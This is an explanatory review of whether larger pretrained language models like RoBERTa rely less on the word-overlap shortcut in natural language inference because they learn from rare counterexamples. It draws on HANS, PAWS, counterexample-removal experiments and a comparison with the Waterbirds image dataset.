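# Do larger language models avoid shortcuts by learning from rare counterexamples?

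## What is a shortcut, and what counts as a counterexample to it?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning system solves a task with a rule that works on most of its training examples but is not the rule its designers intended. For example, a network that has seen cows mostly on grassland may learn to detect grass, and then miss a cow on a beach. Language models, which are neural networks trained on large bodies of text, also learn shortcuts. On some tests for shortcuts, larger models rely on them less often than smaller ones, and researchers disagree about why. One proposed explanation is that larger models learn from the tiny fraction of training examples on which the shortcut fails.

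Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ in some systematic way. Their toy example is a small network that tells pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scored well on new pictures of the same kind, but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions, so it had learned location. Shape would also have solved the original task, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules fit pictures from the original source equally well, so testing on more of them could not show which rule the network had learned, and a person has to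 decide that shape is the intended one.

A model's in-distribution accuracy is its score on test data from the same source as its training data. A challenge set is a test set on which a known shortcut gives wrong answers for some or all of the items, and robust accuracy is the model's score on it.

### Natural language inference and the word-overlap rule

The best-studied shortcut in language models occurs in natural language inference. In this task, the model receives a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him", and "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The premise "okay well i live in Carrollton" is neutral towards "I have a house in Carrollton", because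 the speaker might rent a flat.

These pairs come from MultiNLI, the corpus that Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) presented in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. For each premise, taken from existing text, crowdworkers wrote three hypotheses: one definitely correct given the premise, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. The three labels are therefore about equally common. The training set has 392,702 pairs, with premises from fiction, government documents, the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel guides.

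Researchers seldom train a model on these pairs from scratch. They start with a pretrained model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. Pretraining hides some of the words in more than three billion words of ordinary text and adjusts BERT's weights (about 110 million numbers in the smaller version) until it predicts the hidden words well. Fine-tuning adds a new output layer that turns BERT's internal representation of a sentence pair into a score for each label. It then trains the new layer and the old weights together on the MultiNLI pairs, usually for three or four passes through the data. The fine-tuned model labels about 84% of unseen MultiNLI pairs correctly, compared with about 36% for always choosing the most common label.

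Part of that 84% may come from a rule that ignores grammar. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) give the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The correct label is entailment. If the premise is instead "The actor was paid by the judge", the hypothesis no longer follows. Both premises contain the same words, so a model that predicts entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise labels the first example correctly and the second incorrectly.

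Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, define word overlap as a ratio:

overlap = |h ∩ p| / |h|

Here h stands for the words of the hypothesis and p for those of the premise, so the ratio is the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. This overlap is 1 in both examples about the judge and the actor. The shortcut is to predict entailment whenever the overlap is 1. It gives no prediction for pairs with lower overlap, so the model must rely on something else for those.

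The cut-off at 1 matters. Rajaee and colleagues tested a fine-tuned BERT on SNLI, an older inference corpus whose premises are image captions, after sorting the pairs by overlap. At an overlap of exactly 1, BERT labelled 99.7% of the entailment pairs correctly but only 13.3% of the non-entailment pairs. Between 0.8 and just under 1, the figures were 92.9% and 83.0%. The bias towards entailment therefore nearly disappears once the hypothesis contains a word or two that the premise lacks, so the common phrase "high overlap" is too loose a description of the shortcut. When the overlap was above 0 but below 0.2, BERT leaned towards non-entailment instead, getting 96.7% of the non-entailment pairs right and 55.5% of the entailment pairs. This is a separate shortcut that the standard challenge set does not test for.

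### HANS

That standard challenge set is HANS, short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems. McCoy and colleagues built its 30,000 pairs from thirty sentence templates, generating 1,000 from each. One template yields the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" with the hypothesis "The actor ran". The templates target three versions of the overlap rule, which they call heuristics.

| Heuristic | Predicts entailment when the hypothesis is | A pair it gets right | A pair it gets wrong |
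|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made of words from the premise | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" → "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" → "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" → "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" → "The lawyer danced" |
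| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted" → "The judges shouted" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" → "The actor slept" |

The heuristics are nested, since a clause of the premise is also a run of its words, and a run of its words has full overlap. To keep the categories separate, McCoy and colleagues excluded runs of words from the lexical-overlap pairs and complete units from the subsequence pairs. They also tried to remove irrelevant reasons for a model to pass or fail. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in either order, so that a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it is absurd, as "The book read the student" would be. Where a template requires a verb that takes particular constructions, they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in each of those constructions in the MultiNLI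 training set.

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, while MultiNLI splits non-entailment into neutral and contradiction. McCoy and colleagues merged those two because many of their pairs could be read as either. For example, if the premise is "The actor was helped by the judge" and the hypothesis is "The actor helped the judge", the label could be neutral, because the actor may also have helped the judge, or contradiction, because most readers would infer that he did not. To score a model trained on three labels, they take its highest-scoring label and count neutral and contradiction as non-entailment.

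For each heuristic, five templates produce entailment pairs and five produce non-entailment pairs. A model that always outputs "entailment" gets 15,000 pairs right and 15,000 wrong, a score of 50%. Random guessing also scores 50%, so telling the two apart requires separate scores for the entailment and non-entailment pairs. In McCoy and colleagues' test, BERT scored between 95% and 99% on the entailment pairs, depending on the heuristic, and between 4% and 16% on the non-entailment pairs. Crowdworkers who took a sample of HANS found it fairly hard, scoring 76% overall, but they did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so their mistakes did not lean towards entailment.

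Because HANS has equal numbers of entailment and non-entailment pairs, a model that gets nearly all the entailment pairs right has an accuracy on the non-entailment pairs of roughly twice its overall score minus 100. An overall score of 70% then means that the model mislabels about 60% of the pairs on which the shortcut fails.

### PAWS

A similar shortcut in paraphrase detection, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, is to assume that sentences with the same words have the same meaning. The usual training corpus for this task is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which has about 364,000 training pairs of questions from the website Quora. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) found roughly 1,000 pairs in the corpus whose two questions use exactly the same words. The shortcut fails on only about 20% of these, which are not paraphrases.

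To build PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that tags the words of a sentence by part of speech, or as the name of a person, place or organisation, and then refills those slots with the same words in a different arrangement. The program uses a language model to score the candidates and keeps only those nearly as fluent as the original. For example, it turns "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" Annotators corrected or rejected clumsy sentences. Five raters then judged whether the two sentences in each pair were paraphrases, and the dataset includes only pairs on which at least four agreed.

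Swapping words in a sentence usually changes its meaning, so the researchers added pairs made by back translation for the sentences from Wikipedia. They translated each sentence into German and back into English, which mostly produces true paraphrases. They skipped this step for the Quora questions because the translation models handled them badly.

The Quora part of PAWS, the challenge set for QQP, has only 677 pairs. Unlike HANS, it is not balanced, so a score of 50% has no special meaning. About 31.3% of its pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always follows the shortcut scores about 31%, while one that always outputs "not a paraphrase" scores about 69%. BERT fine-tuned on QQP scored 33.5%, barely above the score from always following the shortcut.

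### Counterexamples and what they cost

A counterexample to a shortcut is a training example on which the shortcut gives the wrong label. The non-entailment pairs in HANS don't count, even though the overlap rule fails on them too, because a model is ordinarily only tested on them and cannot learn from them. In MultiNLI, a counterexample is a full-overlap pair labeled neutral or contradiction. In QQP, it is a pair of questions with the same words but different meanings. Many papers call these counterexamples minority examples.

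In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) counted 727 counterexamples in MultiNLI (about 0.19% of training pairs) and 247 in QQP (about 0.07% of training pairs).

McCoy and colleagues found 261 counterexamples in MultiNLI and 2,158 pairs that support the shortcut, so the shortcut would be right in about 89% of the cases where it applies. Rajaee and colleagues found 782 counterexamples in a 66,000-pair subset of the corpus, more than Tu and colleagues found in the whole of it. The counts probably differ because the researchers handled punctuation, capital letters and repeated words differently, which changes which sentences count as having the same words. On any of these counts, counterexamples make up well under 1% of the data.

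The counterexamples also differ in how strongly they count against the rule. Some look just like HANS examples, such as the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". Of the 261 that McCoy and colleagues found, 133 are weaker evidence because the premise has a negation that is missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could fit those by learning a second shortcut, that a dropped negation means contradiction, and still keep the overlap rule. Tu and colleagues put 85% of their 727 pairs in the lexical-overlap category, which leaves only about 110 for the subsequence and constituent heuristics together.

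Ignoring every counterexample lowers a model's training accuracy on MultiNLI by at most 0.19 percentage points. A model that labels every training pair correctly, except that it predicts entailment whenever the overlap is 1, gets 727 of 392,702 pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 99.81%. A real model loses less, because it would get some of those 727 pairs wrong anyway. On QQP, the most a model can lose is 0.07 points.

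Test data from the same source as the training data contain counterexamples at about the same rate, so the standard test cannot expose the shortcut either. MultiNLI's development set, which researchers use for testing because the official test labels are not public, has 9,815 pairs from the same genres as the training data. About 18 of them should be counterexamples, so the shortcut could lower accuracy by at most about 0.18 percentage points. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the output layer. The 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the development set, a spread of 1.2 points, which is more than six times that loss. The same models scored from 0% to 66% on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object ("The doctor visited the lawyer",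 "The lawyer visited the doctor").

A model therefore gains almost no in-distribution accuracy by giving up the shortcut, yet larger pretrained models do partly give it up on HANS. Tu and colleagues attribute this to the 727 pairs, partly because accuracy on HANS drops when they remove such pairs from the training data. Their claim, the counterexample explanation, is that larger pretrained models are more robust to a shortcut mainly because they generalize better from the few counterexamples in their fine-tuning data. If those counterexamples are absent or too scarce, a larger model should follow the shortcut about as closely as a small one.

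## How much less do larger pretrained models rely on word overlap?

In 2020, Tu and colleagues compared five models. Four were pretrained, namely the base and large versions of BERT and of RoBERTa, Facebook's 2019 reworking of BERT. Google had pretrained BERT on about 16 gigabytes of text, and Facebook had pretrained RoBERTa on about 160. The fifth model was a BERT-base with random starting weights, included to test how much a model can learn from the MultiNLI pairs alone. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned each model five times with different random seeds, for 20 passes through the data, and kept the version with the best in-distribution accuracy from each run.

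The BERT without pretraining scored 49.9% on HANS, about what a model gets by always predicting entailment. The pretrained models scored between 62.5% and 77.1%, and scores rose with model size and the amount of pretraining text. A year later, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, added four miniature BERTs to the comparison, along with ALBERT, a Google model designed to need fewer parameters. They ran each model three times with the standard training program from Hugging Face, a widely used software library. All figures in the table except the parameter counts are percentages.

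| Model | Parameters (millions) | MultiNLI, Tu and colleagues | HANS, Tu and colleagues | MultiNLI, Bhargava and colleagues | HANS, Bhargava and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 110 | 67.9 | 49.9 | – | – |
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | – | – | 64.5 | 50.0 |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 | – | – | 72.3 | 51.0 |
| BERT-small | 29.1 | – | – | 76.5 | 50.4 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | – | – | 79.6 | 51.0 |
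| BERT-base | 110 | 84.5 | 62.5 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 86.2 | 71.4 | 85.9 | 72.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 87.4 | 74.1 | 87.5 | 73.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 89.1 | 77.1 | 90.3 | 80.0 |
| ALBERT-base | 11 | – | – | 83.1 | 66.6 |
| ALBERT-large | 17 | – | – | 85.1 | 70.6 |

Nearly all the errors fall on the non-entailment pairs, so in Tu and colleagues' runs, BERT-base mislabels roughly 75% of those pairs and RoBERTa-large roughly 46%. In Bhargava and colleagues' runs, RoBERTa-large mislabels about 40%. The largest models of 2020 and 2021 therefore relied on word overlap much less than BERT-base did, but they still mislabeled a large share of the non-entailment pairs.

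Among the smaller models, from BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, accuracy on MultiNLI rises by 15 points while accuracy on HANS stays at 50% or 51%. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that size helps only past a certain threshold. But a model that always follows the word-overlap shortcut also scores 50% on HANS, so we can't tell from these scores whether BERT-medium relies on the shortcut any less than BERT-tiny does.

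### Parameters, pretraining text and skill at the task

A "larger" model in this table may have more parameters, more pretraining text or higher accuracy on MultiNLI, and it often has all three.

Parameter count alone predicts little. ALBERT-base and BERT-mini each have about 11 million parameters, but ALBERT-base scored 66.6% on HANS and BERT-mini scored 51.0%. ALBERT-base has twelve layers, like BERT-base, but far fewer parameters because all its layers share the same weights. ALBERT-large came within 1.4 points of BERT-large, which has twenty times as many parameters. RoBERTa-base beat BERT-large in both studies with little more than a third of its parameters. So if there is a threshold, it is not a particular number of parameters. It could still be an amount of computation, since ALBERT-base does about as much per sentence as BERT-base, and the miniature BERTs, with two to eight layers,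 do far less.

The effect of pretraining text is easiest to see by comparing BERT and RoBERTa at equal size, because they share an architecture. In Tu and colleagues' runs, switching from BERT to RoBERTa added 11.6 points on HANS for the base models and 5.7 for the large ones. Tripling the parameters added 8.9 points for BERT and 3.0 for RoBERTa. By these figures, tenfold more text helped somewhat more than threefold more parameters, and each helped less once the other was in place. But Facebook also pretrained RoBERTa for longer and changed how the procedure hides words, so the difference can't be attributed to the text alone.

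Accuracy on MultiNLI tracks accuracy on HANS more closely than either. Tu and colleagues' five models rank in the same order on both. So do Bhargava and colleagues' six best models, except that BERT-base is 0.7 points ahead of ALBERT-base on MultiNLI and 12.6 points behind it on HANS. Giving up the shortcut would raise MultiNLI accuracy by at most 0.19 points, so it cannot explain the higher scores there. Those scores suggest that the larger models are better at inference in general, and that some of this ability carries over to sentences with the same words in a different order.

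Testing whether size improves robustness beyond what higher MultiNLI accuracy brings would require models of different sizes with equal MultiNLI accuracy. ALBERT-base and BERT-base come closest, and BERT-base's extra parameters didn't help it on HANS. ALBERT-base did better with a tenth of the parameters, and the two models tied at about 69% when Bhargava and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own training program.

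High MultiNLI accuracy doesn't guarantee a good HANS score. BERT-base scored 83.7% on MultiNLI with the first program and 84% with the second, but its HANS score rose from 54.0% to 69%.

### The missing gain on PAWS

The gains on HANS do not carry over to paraphrase detection. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned the same five models on Quora Question Pairs and tested them on the Quora part of PAWS. BERT without pretraining scored 40.6%. With pretraining, BERT-base scored 36.1%, BERT-large 40.1%, RoBERTa-base 42.6% and RoBERTa-large 39.5%. Pretraining raised in-distribution accuracy from 83.0% to between 89.0% and 91.5% without making the models more robust.

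A model can score around 40% without paying any attention to word order. Always following the shortcut gives 31.3% on this test set. A model that follows the shortcut on three quarters of the pairs and answers "not a paraphrase" on the remaining quarter, picked at random, is right on 31.3% of the first group and 68.7% of the second, or about 40.6% overall. The BERT without pretraining gets that score, perhaps only because a weaker model departs from the shortcut more haphazardly and is sometimes right by chance. Pretrained BERT-base may do worse because it has learned the shortcut more thoroughly.

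The differences among the other three pretrained models are too small to interpret. On a test this small, a single run has a sampling error of about two points, and RoBERTa-large's scores had a standard deviation of almost five points across seeds.

Tu and colleagues attribute the contrast with HANS to the longer, more complex sentences in PAWS, from which a model would need more counterexamples to learn. Whatever the reason, a gain on one challenge set is weak evidence of a gain on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) concludes more broadly that language models' performance outside the training distribution varies so much that a fair evaluation must span several test sets.

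### How far to trust a HANS score

Researchers usually measure the gain from larger models against BERT-base, but BERT-base's score on HANS varies widely between research groups. Bhargava and colleagues found published scores from 50.0% to 62.5%, yet they averaged 69% over 16 runs with the same architecture and only four passes of fine-tuning. They could not trace the difference to a single cause. Longer fine-tuning helps, but implementation details may matter too, such as the batch size (the number of examples processed before each weight update).

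Scores also vary by chance. Across McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs, BERT-base scored from 5% to 55% on the non-entailment pairs of the lexical-overlap category.

Newer replications report different accuracies on HANS. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, followed the set-up of that 100-run study, which Min had also worked on. Their models averaged 52% over ten runs, compared with 57% in the earlier study, with the same 84% on MultiNLI. They labelled 94.7% of all HANS pairs as entailment. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, reports 59.0% over three runs.

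Two other recent papers, *Beyond Accuracy* (Delbari and Pilehvar, 2025) and *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), fine-tuned both BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, so we can compare the gap between the two models across implementations. *UNMASK* studies automatic methods for finding shortcuts.

| HANS accuracy (%) | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | 62.5 | 74.1 | 11.6 |
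| Bhargava and colleagues, standard program | 54.0 | 73.1 | 19.1 |
| Bhargava and colleagues, own program | 69 | 77.7 | 9 |
| Delbari and Pilehvar | 65.0 | 74.4 | 9.4 |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | 52.4 | 74.5 | 22.1 |

RoBERTa-base outscores BERT-base every time, and its score varies little, with four of the five results between 73% and 75%. BERT-base's scores range over almost 17 points, so the size of the gap depends mostly on how well BERT-base did. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but a claim such as "RoBERTa is 22 points more robust" applies to only one training set-up.

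Part of the 22-point gap comes from the training schedule. Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned both models for five passes over the training data, but BERT-base processed 1,024 pairs per update and RoBERTa-base 450, so BERT-base received about 1,900 updates and RoBERTa-base about 4,400. BERT-base's learning rate (the size of each update) also rose gradually over the first 2,000 steps. If a step means one update, as it usually does, training ended before the learning rate reached its full value.

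Models other than BERT and RoBERTa also tended to do better on HANS when they did better on MultiNLI. In Delbari and Pilehvar's tests, DistilBERT, a compressed BERT with half the layers, got 9.6% of the non-entailment pairs in HANS right, compared with 32.4% for BERT-base and 50.1% for RoBERTa-base. Their MultiNLI scores were 82.1%, 84.3% and 87.5%. In Alavi's runs, DeBERTa-v3-base, a Microsoft model from 2021, scored 90.2% on MultiNLI and 77.3% on HANS. The much larger Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 87.7% and 67.7% after one pass through the data.

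### Which pairs the larger models get right

An overall HANS score also hides large differences between the three heuristics. Ravuru and Srivastava break down accuracy on the non-entailment pairs:

| Heuristic | BERT-base (%) | RoBERTa-base (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 9.5 | 80.5 |
| Subsequence | 1.4 | 30.2 |
| Constituent | 5.3 | 40.7 |

RoBERTa-base usually recognises that "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". But it wrongly predicts entailment for about 70% of the subsequence pairs, such as "The senator near the lawyer danced" with "The lawyer danced". DeBERTa-v3-base, a stronger model, gets only 30.1% right in its worst category. A higher overall score can therefore come largely from improvement on one heuristic, while the model still gets most counterexamples to the other two wrong.

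Learning from counterexamples could explain this pattern. Most of the counterexamples in MultiNLI belong to the lexical-overlap category, so a model that learns from them should improve most there. Tu and colleagues make this argument about their own results, but their figures support it only weakly. On entailment and non-entailment pairs combined, RoBERTa-base was more accurate than BERT-base by 12.7 points on lexical overlap (88.5% against 75.8%), 10.9 points on constituents (70.0% against 59.1%) and 11.2 points on subsequences (63.9% against 52.7%). These gains are close to equal, given that the scores vary by several points between seeds.

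Ravuru and Srivastava's figures show the expected concentration much more clearly, but they compare RoBERTa-base with an unusually weak BERT-base. Lexical overlap may also be the easiest category. Noticing that two people have swapped roles could take less grammatical skill than noticing that "the lawyer danced" is not a clause of the premise, and a better pretrained model might notice the swap without counterexamples. The scores are consistent with both this explanation and learning from counterexamples, and distinguishing the two requires changing the counterexamples in the training data.

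## What happens when the counterexamples are removed from training?

If larger models avoid shortcuts by learning from rare counterexamples, they should lose their lead when the fine-tuning data contain none. Researchers have removed counterexamples from datasets of sentence pairs and bird photographs. Robust accuracy usually collapses in both large and small models, but it is less clear whether learning from counterexamples explains the gap between them.

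### Removing pairs in order of word overlap

Tu and colleagues sorted the roughly 262,000 non-entailment pairs in MultiNLI by word overlap and deleted those with the most overlap first, so that the pairs most like the misleading half of HANS went first. They fine-tuned several pretrained models on the remaining data, tested them on HANS, and repeated the procedure with more pairs deleted. As a control, they deleted equal numbers of training pairs at random.

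Deleting training pairs at random did not change accuracy on HANS. Deleting pairs chosen by word overlap lowered accuracy for every model, and it kept falling as more pairs were deleted. With 6.4% of pairs deleted, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50%, no better than a model without pretraining.

The journal version of the paper by Tu and colleagues is inconsistent about what the 6.4% is a share of. In the text it is 6.4% "of counterexamples", but in the figure caption it is a fraction of the training data. If the text were right, deleting 47 of the 727 counterexamples would have removed nearly all the benefit of pretraining, which is hard to believe. The caption is more plausible, and it implies that the researchers deleted about 25,000 pairs, roughly 35 times the number of counterexamples.

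Nearly all of those 25,000 pairs are therefore not strict counterexamples, because their hypotheses contain at least one word that the premise lacks. In a made-up example, the premise "The actor paid the judge" and the hypothesis "The young judge paid the actor" have an overlap of 5/6. The rule "predict entailment when the overlap is 1" doesn't apply to this pair, but a model could still learn from it that word order matters. All 727 strict counterexamples are gone once 0.19% of the data is removed, so the collapse at 6.4% removed does not show how much of the damage comes from losing them and how much from losing the other high-overlap pairs.

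Deleting a narrower set of examples did have an effect in paraphrase detection. Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base on several tasks at once. Deleting 228 Quora pairs with the same words but different meanings lowered its PAWS score by 7.7 points, while deleting 228 random pairs lowered it by 1.6 points.

The larger models also collapsed on HANS. RoBERTa-large, the largest model with the most pretraining text, appeared to hold up only slightly better than the others as more counterexamples were removed.

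### Which examples the models need

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, chose which examples to delete by clustering instead of word overlap, so they didn't need to know the shortcut in advance. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on a dataset and extracted the model's vector for each example. They grouped similar vectors, fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model to predict each example's group, and sorted the new model's vectors into ten clusters. The second model was necessary because ordinary clustering tends to put examples with the same label together, and the method needs clusters with mixed labels.

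The most common label in each cluster is its majority label. If most pairs in a cluster are entailment, for example, the neutral and contradiction pairs are exceptions to whatever pattern the cluster shares. Reif and Schwartz call these exceptions "anti-biased" examples. They could well include strict counterexamples to the word-overlap rule, but they could also include pairs that violate a different pattern.

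Deleting the anti-biased examples left 79% of MultiNLI and 82% of QQP. Reif and Schwartz fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the full data, the reduced data, and a random subset of the same size as the reduced data, with three seeds each. They tested the MultiNLI models on HANS and the QQP models on PAWS. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training data | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
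|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 99.8 | 56.5 | 94.2 | 17.7 |
| Random subset of equal size | 99.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 13.4 |
| Anti-biased examples deleted | 99.8 | 2.9 | 95.6 | 4.9 |

Removing a random 21% of the training data lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy on HANS by less than a point. When the anti-biased 21% was removed instead, the model predicted entailment for nearly every HANS pair. Its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI test pairs fell by only about two points, so it still learned the task as the standard test measures it.

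The effect on PAWS is smaller, partly because RoBERTa-large already got fewer than one in five non-duplicates right when trained on the full data. Training on the random subset also lowered the PAWS score by 4.3 points, and removing the anti-biased examples lowered it by a further 8.5. The scores imply that about 44% of the test pairs are duplicates, compared with 31% in the Quora part of PAWS. Reif and Schwartz therefore probably used a different part of PAWS, and their scores aren't comparable with those of Tu and colleagues.

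The deletions here were even larger than in the word-overlap experiment. The deleted 21% of MultiNLI is about 82,000 pairs, more than a hundred times the 727 strict counterexamples. The method was also designed to find deletions that lower accuracy. Reif and Schwartz chose two of its settings by testing combinations on a dataset of film reviews and keeping the one that lowered accuracy the most.

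The drop in accuracy depends heavily on which examples are removed, even when the number stays the same. Reif and Schwartz also tried deleting the pairs that RoBERTa-base found hardest to learn, or those it found hardest when it saw only the hypothesis. For each method, they built a matching test set of only the anti-biased pairs from the MultiNLI development data. RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the matching test set fell by 8.2 points when the hard-to-learn pairs were deleted and by 11.5 points when the pairs that were hard from the hypothesis alone were deleted. With the clustering method, it fell by 21.4 points, from 71.9% to 50.5%.

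Reif and Schwartz then put back 10%, 20%, 35%, 50% and 70% of the anti-biased examples. Returning 20% closed about half the gap to full training on the anti-biased test set. Further examples helped much less, and even with 70% back, RoBERTa-large still scored below the model trained on all the data. Two standard debiasing methods closed almost none of the gap when trained only on the reduced data.

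The shape of this curve fits the idea that a strong model can learn a lot from relatively few exceptions. But the smallest step on the curve, 20% of the deleted MultiNLI pairs, is about 16,500 pairs, which would be 5% of the new training set. The counterexample explanation concerns only 0.19% of the training data. The curve also measures accuracy on the anti-biased test set, not on HANS, so it doesn't show how many pairs RoBERTa-large needs before it stops predicting entailment from word overlap.

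Rajaee and colleagues came closer to isolating the strict counterexamples, and found that removing them made little difference. They used a method from *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019), which fine-tunes a model twice, first on all the data and then on only the examples that a model never learned or learned and forgot. Rajaee and colleagues identified about 66,000 such pairs in MultiNLI, using a simple model that averages the words of each sentence and so ignores their order. In the second round of fine-tuning, they left out either the 782 non-entailment pairs with full overlap or all 6,350 with an overlap of at least 0.8.

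| Fine-tuning | BERT-base, HANS non-entailment (%) | RoBERTa-base, HANS non-entailment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First round only | 29.3 | 48.2 |
| Second round on all 66,000 pairs | 55.9 | 69.7 |
| Second round without the 782 pairs | 50.3 | 66.1 |
| Second round without the 6,350 pairs | 51.1 | 60.8 |

Rajaee and colleagues conclude that these pairs are not the main reason the second round works. That is fair for BERT-base, which kept about four fifths of its gain in both cases, but RoBERTa-base lost about 40% of its gain without the 6,350 pairs. Its overall HANS score barely changed (78.4% instead of 78.9%), but only because it went back to predicting entailment more often, which raised its accuracy on the entailment pairs from 88.1% to 95.9%.

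The first round still included all of these pairs, so the models had already seen them three times. The experiment therefore does not contradict Tu and colleagues' result, because models may need to see the counterexamples at some point but not again in the second round. But it suggests that much of the second round's benefit comes from other difficult pairs. If so, a larger model's advantage on HANS might come from the same broad pool of difficult pairs and depend little on the 727.

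### Removing pictures of waterbirds on land

Researchers can run a cleaner version of the experiment on image models, because they can build the shortcut themselves. The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto land or water backgrounds that mostly match the type of bird. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A model that uses only the background gets the last two groups wrong. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

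In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) removed up to 90% of the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, leaving as few as about five. They compared a vision transformer (ViT), which splits an image into patches and relates every patch to every other, with BiT, a convolutional network that processes an image by combining small neighbouring regions. Google had pretrained both on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 12.8 million labelled images.

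With all 56 counterexamples in training, worst-group accuracy was 85.5% for the ViT and 75.1% for BiT. Both accuracies fell as more counterexamples were removed, but BiT's fell faster and was close to random guessing at 90% removal. The ViT did better at every fraction, and Ghosal and colleagues conclude that it is more robust because it generalizes better from the counterexamples.

This comparison doesn't test the effect of size, since the ViT has 21.8 million parameters and BiT has 23.5 million. The ViT could also keep its lead as counterexamples are removed because it was already better at recognising birds before it saw any of these pictures.

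The most informative results on the effect of size come from models that all saw the same 56 pictures but had different pretraining. Ghosal and colleagues compared pretraining on ImageNet-21k with pretraining on ImageNet-1k, which has 1.3 million images. The journal version of their paper, Ghosal and Li (2023), added three more families of models. Each cell in the table gives figures for the smallest, middle and largest model in the family.

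| Family | Parameters (millions) | Worst-group accuracy after ImageNet-1k (%) | Worst-group accuracy after ImageNet-21k (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 5.6 / 21.8 / 86.1 | 41.8 / 46.7 / 44.6 | 71.7 / 85.5 / 89.3 |
| DeiT-III (transformer) | 21.8 / 38.3 / 85.8 | 65.1 / 69.8 / 69.6 | 76.2 / 80.8 / 82.5 |
| Swin (transformer) | 27.5 / 48.8 / 86.7 | 50.7 / 62.5 / 61.7 | 78.5 / 83.2 / 87.5 |
| ConvNeXt (convolutional) | 27.9 / 49.5 / 87.5 | 63.2 / 67.6 / 66.1 | 69.6 / 74.2 / 76.7 |
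| BiT (convolutional) | 23.5 / 42.5 / 211 | 63.5 / 64.9 / 60.3 | 75.1 / 77.5 / 80.5 |

After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, larger models did better in every family. After pretraining on ImageNet-1k, the largest model did slightly worse than the middle one in every family, although the middle one still beat the smallest. For the original ViTs, a fifteenfold increase in parameters added 17.6 points after ImageNet-21k and 2.8 after ImageNet-1k. The ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-1k had different data augmentation (random changes to the training images), so the pretraining set is not the only difference in that row, but the pattern is much the same in the other four.

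Extra parameters alone, then, did not help a model learn more from 56 counterexamples. Any gains the larger models made came from size and extensive pretraining together.

Ghosal and Li also tested whether robustness came from pretrained features alone. They froze the pretrained weights and trained only a new output layer on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 0.1% for the smallest ViT, 35.9% for the middle one and 68.3% for the largest, all well below the scores after full fine-tuning. They conclude that robustness doesn't simply come from strong pretrained features. But the gap between the smallest and largest ViT was 68 points with frozen weights and only about 18 points after full fine-tuning. Much of the difference between sizes was therefore present before fine-tuning changed the weights, although the output layer's training data did include the 56 counterexamples.

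### Does removal explain the gap between sizes?

The removal experiments rule out the idea that a larger pretrained model resists the shortcut regardless of its fine-tuning data. When Reif and Schwartz deleted the anti-biased examples, RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the non-entailment pairs of HANS fell from 56.5% to 2.9%. This shows that the model needs counterexamples, but not that they explain its lead over a smaller one. Both models could need counterexamples even if the larger one's lead doesn't come from using them better.

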